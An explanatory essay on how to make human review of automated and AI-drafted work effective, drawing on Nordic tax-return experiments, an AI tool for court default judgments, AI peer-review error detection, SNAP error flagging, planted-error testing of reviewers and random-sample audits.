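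In 2001, the Swedish government argued that the signature was valuable partly because people who have signed find it easier to accept a penalty. That is fair if signing gave them a real chance to find the mistake, but otherwise the signature makes them readier to accept blame for something they could not have prevented.

Green still allows for human review of automated work, but before an agency adopts a system, he wants it to show that the system suits the task and to present evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. He also wants the public to be able to contest the decision. These requirements are demanding and would delay some useful systems. They also leave open who should answer for an error that gets through a well-designed review, where the case for some personal liability remains strong. For example, a doctor who has enough time, can see the patient's message and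 can rewrite the drafted reply should bear some responsibility for an error she misses.

The tax rules already base penalties partly on who could have corrected the error. A Danish taxpayer faces no penalty for a wrong figure that the agency stopped her from changing, and a Swedish taxpayer owes no surcharge if the agency had the right figure all along. Under the same principle, a lawyer would be to blame for an invented citation in an AI draft if she could have looked it up in a minute. The developer or the employer would bear more of the blame if an agent had silently left out a file that the reviewer could not have known about.

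Workload also limits how much a reviewer can check. Suppose an employer asks her to approve 60 briefs like Lijo's in an eight-hour day. A full check takes 27 minutes, so she has time for 17. The threat of a lawsuit might make her choose those 17 more carefully or refuse to sign the rest, but she would still need 19 more hours to check the other 43.

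## What makes reviewers check a draft before they approve it?

The threat of a penalty may make a reviewer want to find errors, but it doesn't help her locate them. A message can point her to a likely mistake, and Norway's tax agency has tested one such message on thousands of taxpayers.

### A letter asking for a second look

Norway also sends out prefilled returns, and employees correct them or add deductions in April. *Does perceived risk of future audits explain the behavioral effects* (Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on returns for 2017. The tax agency used a statistical model to score taxpayers by how likely their deductions were to be wrong, then randomly divided the roughly 15,000 with the highest scores into three groups. Auditors checked the first group's deductions from their desks and asked for documentation where they needed it. The second group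 got a letter asking them to recheck the deductions they had entered. The third group got neither.

The letter arrived after the recipients had filed. It said that six out of ten taxpayers in the same situation made mistakes with such deductions, and that recipients had to provide documentation if the agency asked.

| | Neither | Letter | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered their own deductions | 0.5% | 11.0% | 1.4% |
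| Agency corrected their deductions | 6.1% | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Entered deductions of over 1,000 kroner the next year | 66% | 61% | 54% |
| Cost per taxpayer, in kroner | – | 266 | 1,333 |
| Extra tax over two years, in kroner | – | 1,721 | 9,123 |

If about 65% of the letter group had also claimed too much, only about one in six of those people corrected their claims. The corrections were large, averaging 34,000 kroner.

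One in six is a low response rate for a message that named the right part of the form and was usually justified. But some recipients must have known that their deductions were false and kept them, so the rate doesn't only reflect how often people found errors. They risked little, since fewer than 1% of audited taxpayers in an earlier Norwegian sample received a penalty. A professional who gains nothing from an error in an AI draft may respond more often. The experiment also covered only deductions that people had entered themselves, so it doesn't show whether a letter would make them check a prefilled figure.

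The letter cost a fifth as much as an audit, but each krone spent on letters brought in slightly less tax, about 6.5 kroner compared with about 6.8 for audits. However, an agency can send letters to people it doesn't have enough auditors to check.

Kotsadam and colleagues think better knowledge of the rules plausibly explains the response to the letter. Even recipients who corrected nothing at the time claimed about 2,900 kroner less the following year than people who had received nothing. Fear of an audit doesn't seem to explain the response, since recipients in a later survey thought an audit no more likely than people who had received nothing. If Kotsadam and colleagues are right, a prompt that explains a common mistake should help a reviewer more than a general warning to be careful.

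### Prompts that people ignore

Denmark sends such messages to a large share of its taxpayers. In spring 2023 the tax agency planned to contact about two million people with 4.7 million letters, secure emails and texts, according to The Local's *Danish tax authorities to contact millions of taxpayers over returns*. The messages concerned missing information, or something to check after the taxpayer had made a change. The agency said it had tailored them more closely than before so that it could send fewer. It has told Folketinget that it plans its campaigns partly from data on where errors often occur. The contact totals don't measure how many people then corrected their returns.

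Many taxpayers evidently do nothing with the draft they receive. *Ingen rentegodtgørelse til overskydende skat i år* (Jensen, 2026), a newsletter from the accounting firm BDO, reports that more than 50,000 Danes a year learn from a message on their notice that they have paid too much into a type of pension account and owe a penalty charge. They could reduce the charge substantially by moving the money, but hardly anyone does. The newsletter also cites tax agency data showing that three million people logged in over the opening weekend in 2025, for an average of 70 seconds. That is enough time to see the refund and not much else, though some of them surely came back later. BDO thinks a thorough check takes about an hour, but it sells tax advice, so it has a reason to think people need more of it.

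Badly aimed prompts waste time. In *Virksomheders valgkampbidrag giver skatteregning*, another BDO newsletter, Hansen (2025) criticizes two mailings to Danish companies. About 600 companies had to confirm that they had not claimed an extra deduction for mineral exploration, though BDO estimates that most of them didn't explore for minerals. Some 3,000 others got a letter about a gap between the wages they had reported and the staff costs in their accounts. The gap arose because the two totals differ in how they count items such as pension contributions. If each of those companies spent an hour finding this out, the mailing took 3,000 hours of work.

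A prompt can be worth following even if it is usually wrong. In Lijo's example, looking up a figure takes three minutes and missing an error wastes 600, so the lookup saves time on average if more than one prompt in 200 exposes an error. But a reviewer who has just followed fifty false prompts in a row may not think the next one is worth following.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

A reviewer could also decide on an answer before reading the draft. A doctor might read the patient's message and type "needs to be seen today" before the drafted reply appears. If the reply recommends rest and fluids, she will notice the conflict. This should help especially with omissions, because her note contains something the draft lacks.

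The evidence that reviewers check better when they answer before seeing the AI system's answer is only suggestive. The dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered first, and most of those who were right stayed right when the AI system then gave them a wrong answer. The people who rated teaching videos for Dong and colleagues also worked alone first, but they still missed many of the planted errors. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI system's answer immediately, so the results don't show whether answering first helped.

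Having reviewers give their own answer before they see the system's might even do some harm, because someone who has committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. When the dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the system's was right, they stuck to their own in 61 of 171 cases.

The main drawback is time. If the reviewer has to work out the whole answer first, the AI draft saves her little work. A one-line judgement is much quicker. A doctor with 30 drafts a day would spend ten minutes on these judgements if each took 20 seconds.

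### Typing a fact instead of ticking a box

In the tax experiments, making people tick a box or confirm a figure did little for accuracy, except on returns that overstated the tax. Denmark went further and required taxpayers to supply a fact, by having them enter their own commuting deduction. The change applied from the 2020 tax year and affected about 360,000 people, according to TEKNIQ's *Slut med automatisk kørselsfradrag på årsopgørelsen* (2020).

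If half of the affected commuters had forgotten the deduction, as Danish donors once forgot their gifts, the number of claimants would have fallen by 180,000. It fell by only about 40,000, from 1.19 million in 2019 to 1.15 million in 2020, according to figures published by Folketinget. The pandemic kept people at home that year, so some of the 40,000 had nothing to claim. Unless many new claimants replaced those who forgot, most of the affected commuters must have entered the deduction. It averaged nearly 17,000 kroner in 2019, far more than a typical gift.

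The total deducted fell by 14%, from 19.9 to 17.1 billion kroner. Some of that could be because people left out journeys that the automatic calculation would have wrongly counted, but working from home would have lowered the total anyway.

Taxpayers can also make mistakes in the figures they enter themselves. Denmark's random audits found slightly more people with incorrect returns for 2021, partly because of mistakes in deductions for commuting, work travel and home services, according to Folketinget.

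The tax agency has since made the entry easier. According to a document on Folketinget's website, the agency built a calculator that does the arithmetic after commuters enter their home address, their workplace and the number of days they travelled.

Designers of AI tools could divide the work in the same way. Before a lawyer approves a contract, the program might ask her to type the earliest date on which the client can terminate it, then compare her answer with the draft. She should have to type the date whether she accepts the draft or changes it. If only changes required typing, the extra work could make her less willing to change the draft, as Beck and colleagues found.

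Software can also refuse an entry that can't be right. According to Skatteministeriet, the Danish agency has added what it calls digital stop blocks, which reject some wrong entries before anyone pays tax or receives a refund based on them. They take none of the taxpayer's time unless she makes a mistake, but they catch only errors that a programmer has foreseen.

### Showing the evidence

Reviewers check faster if they don't have to search for the source. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 66 law students reviewed debt cases from the Los Angeles court, where a creditor can win by default if the debtor doesn't respond. They decided whether each case met seven legal requirements, such as proof of when the debtor last paid. The files averaged about 55 pages. Half the students worked alone, and half had an AI tool that recommended an answer on each requirement and cited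 its evidence.

The tool first finds passages that bear on a requirement. Software then looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it can't find. The AI model writes its recommendation only after this check, with links to the highlighted passages. The check stops the tool from inventing a quotation, though it can still misread a real one.

Students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster, which saved them about a minute and a half per case. The biggest gains came on requirements that meant searching many pages, such as the balance of the debt, where accuracy rose from 86% to 95%.

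The students were reviewing creditors' filings, and the tool was there to help them find other people's mistakes. A lawyer who checks an AI-written brief has to find the AI system's own mistakes. The students had to do the same whenever the tool's recommendation was wrong. They caught most of those errors, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the tool got right.

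The study can't show how much the citations contributed, because the comparison group had no tool at all. The tool alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students who used it did better than the tool alone on six of them, but by at most three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The tool's good recommendations may explain most of the gain. Among the dermatologists, citations sometimes did harm, since those who thought a source supported the wrong answer usually gave up the right one.

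Linking claims to sources still seems worthwhile for drafts based on a known set of documents, because it makes checking faster. Most of the effort goes into building the system. The links don't help reviewers spot a document that the system should have used but didn't.

### Fewer drafts per reviewer

The same court shows how a heavy workload can weaken review. It gets as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases a year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes checking each one against over a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

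Law students without the AI tool rejected 8 of 11 such cases (73%). They had up to ten minutes per case, but they also had recent training and a checklist, so time was not the only difference. Six cases is also a very small sample, because reviewers who catch a third of serious defects would still miss six in a row about 9% of the time.

Giving the attorneys ten minutes per case instead of four would take 3,000 more hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. An employer that can't pay for this has to send fewer drafts to review, or the reviewers will read less of each one.

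### AI as a second checker

An AI checker can read every draft in full at low cost. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten published psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it, and ran the papers through eleven AI systems, including two commercial review tools. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors at a cost of about 30 cents per paper. The worst caught 30 errors. Models released since then may do better.

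Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, but different models caught different errors, so a checker from another developer is likely to be more useful than a second pass by the same model.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Such a statement helps to rule out selective reporting, but no system flagged its absence. If the systems' misses had been unrelated, all eleven would have missed the same error less than 1% of the time. The systems evidently tend to miss the same kinds of error, and human reviewers probably miss some of those kinds too.

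Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and only some concerned the planted errors. The others may identify real flaws in the original papers or be false alarms. At two minutes per comment, a reviewer would need about an hour and 40 minutes to check the comments on each paper. She may also come to assume that the comments cover every error.

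Somebody therefore has to decide which warnings a person should check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this decision for SNAP, the program that helps poor American households buy food. From October 2027, states where payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits. States can have experienced staff recheck some cases before paying, but not every case. A statistical model can identify cases that are likely to contain an error. An AI system could instead flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip.

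In the simulation, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as scores and flags together in the typical state where both approaches brought errors below 6%. Of the 27 places that started above that 6% limit (26 states and Washington, D.C.), the combination was enough in 26, but flags alone were enough in only 19, because Chohlas-Wood assumes that an AI system can't flag a job the applicant never mentioned.

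Much of the advantage follows from his assumptions. He supposes that 80% of flags are right, that checking one takes five minutes, and that staff then correct 80% of the real errors. In 100 minutes they check 20 flags, 16 of them real, and correct about 13. Without flags, he gives them ten minutes to search one part of a case, with a 50% chance of success. In 100 minutes they could correct only five parts, even if all ten contained errors. The advantage remained when he varied the figures, but nobody has yet tested such a system on real case files.

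### Planting errors to measure detection

These measures are of little use to an employer who can't tell whether they work. An employer can find out by planting errors in drafts and checking whether reviewers catch them, which the acceptance rate doesn't show. Airports use this method with baggage screeners. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether she caught it.

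For AI drafts, someone who knows the work inserts one realistic error into each of a random selection of drafts and records the original wording. Reviewers receive these drafts with the others. After a reviewer approves an altered draft, the software holds it until the original passage has been restored, keeping any other corrections the reviewer made. An inserted error counts as caught only if the reviewer corrected that error, not if she made other edits.

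Suppose an employer plants errors in 50 of 1,000 drafts and reviewers catch 30. The detection rate is 60%. With so few errors, chance matters, and the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14,

so the true rate probably lies between about 46% and 74%. If 4% of drafts contain a real error, 1,000 drafts contain 40, and about 16 escape. Given the margin, the number could be anywhere from 11 to 21.

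The employer can also use the planted errors to estimate the real error rate. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and corrected 24 real ones in the same 1,000 drafts, the drafts originally contained about 40 real errors (24 ÷ 0.6).

Planting 50 errors takes more than eight hours at ten minutes each, and reviewers then spend time correcting mistakes that the AI system never made. Halving the margin of error would take 200 planted errors.

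Reviewers may also feel that their employer is trying to trick them by planting errors in drafts. It seems fairer to tell them in advance that some drafts contain planted errors, without saying which, and not to punish individuals for a few misses. Knowing this will probably make them read more carefully, which is a benefit as long as the planting continues, but an employer who measures for a month and then stops will overestimate how careful they are afterward. If a planted error could hurt someone, as in a reply to a patient, using old cases is safer than relying on software to catch the error before release.

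The hardest problem is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Litvak's first set was so easy for the AI models to find that he had to write subtler errors. If he had stopped at the first set, he would have concluded that the models were nearly perfect. An employer can copy errors from earlier drafts, but only those that somebody noticed.

Reporting each kind of error separately helps because the overall catch rate depends on the mix of errors. Suppose reviewers caught 27 of 40 planted wrong statements and three of ten planted omissions. Their overall rate would be 60%, but if half the real errors are omissions, they would catch only about 49% of them all. Ten omissions are also too few for a firm estimate, since catching three is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%.

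### When to check a sample instead

For some work, it is better to release the drafts and check a random sample afterward. In Lijo's example, checking all nine figures in 1,000 briefs takes 450 hours. If 2% of the briefs are wrong, fixing the errors would take 200 hours, less than half the time needed to check everything. Checking 100 briefs at random takes 45 hours and shows roughly how common errors are. If ten of the 100 are wrong, the employer should go back to checking every brief, because at that rate fixing the errors would take 1,000 hours.

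A small sample can also be checked much more thoroughly. Each month, American states draw a random sample of households on SNAP, and auditors reread the files, interview the households again and collect new information. This lets them find income that nobody reported. No state could afford to do this for every household, and a reviewer with five minutes per draft can't do anything similar.

Auditing a random sample also helps an agency decide whom to audit next. In 2013 Norway's tax agency audited a random 15,000 of about 310,000 people who had claimed large deductions. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) reports that around 20% of the wage earners had claimed something they were not entitled to. The agency used the results to build its risk model. When it audited people with the highest risk scores for 2017, it corrected 65% of their returns.

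The sample has to be random, as in the Danish audits. *Skattestyrelsen melder ud* (Børding, 2026) reports that the Danish tax agency announced in November 2026 that it had found errors in 98% of its cases on income from letting homes. In the agency's random sample for 2022, 14% of citizens had errors. An employer who checks only the drafts that clients complain about will get a figure more like the 98%.

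Reviewers should hear about the errors found in the sample. The Norwegians audited in 2013 claimed smaller deductions for at least four years afterward, and the extra tax from those years exceeded what the audits themselves brought in. In the later experiment, only people whose deductions the auditors had changed seem to have claimed less the next year, and many of the others never knew about the audit.

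Sampling is a poor choice when a single error can do serious, irreversible harm. A clinic could send appointment confirmations without approval and check 50 of them a month, but still have a doctor approve every reply to a patient who describes symptoms.
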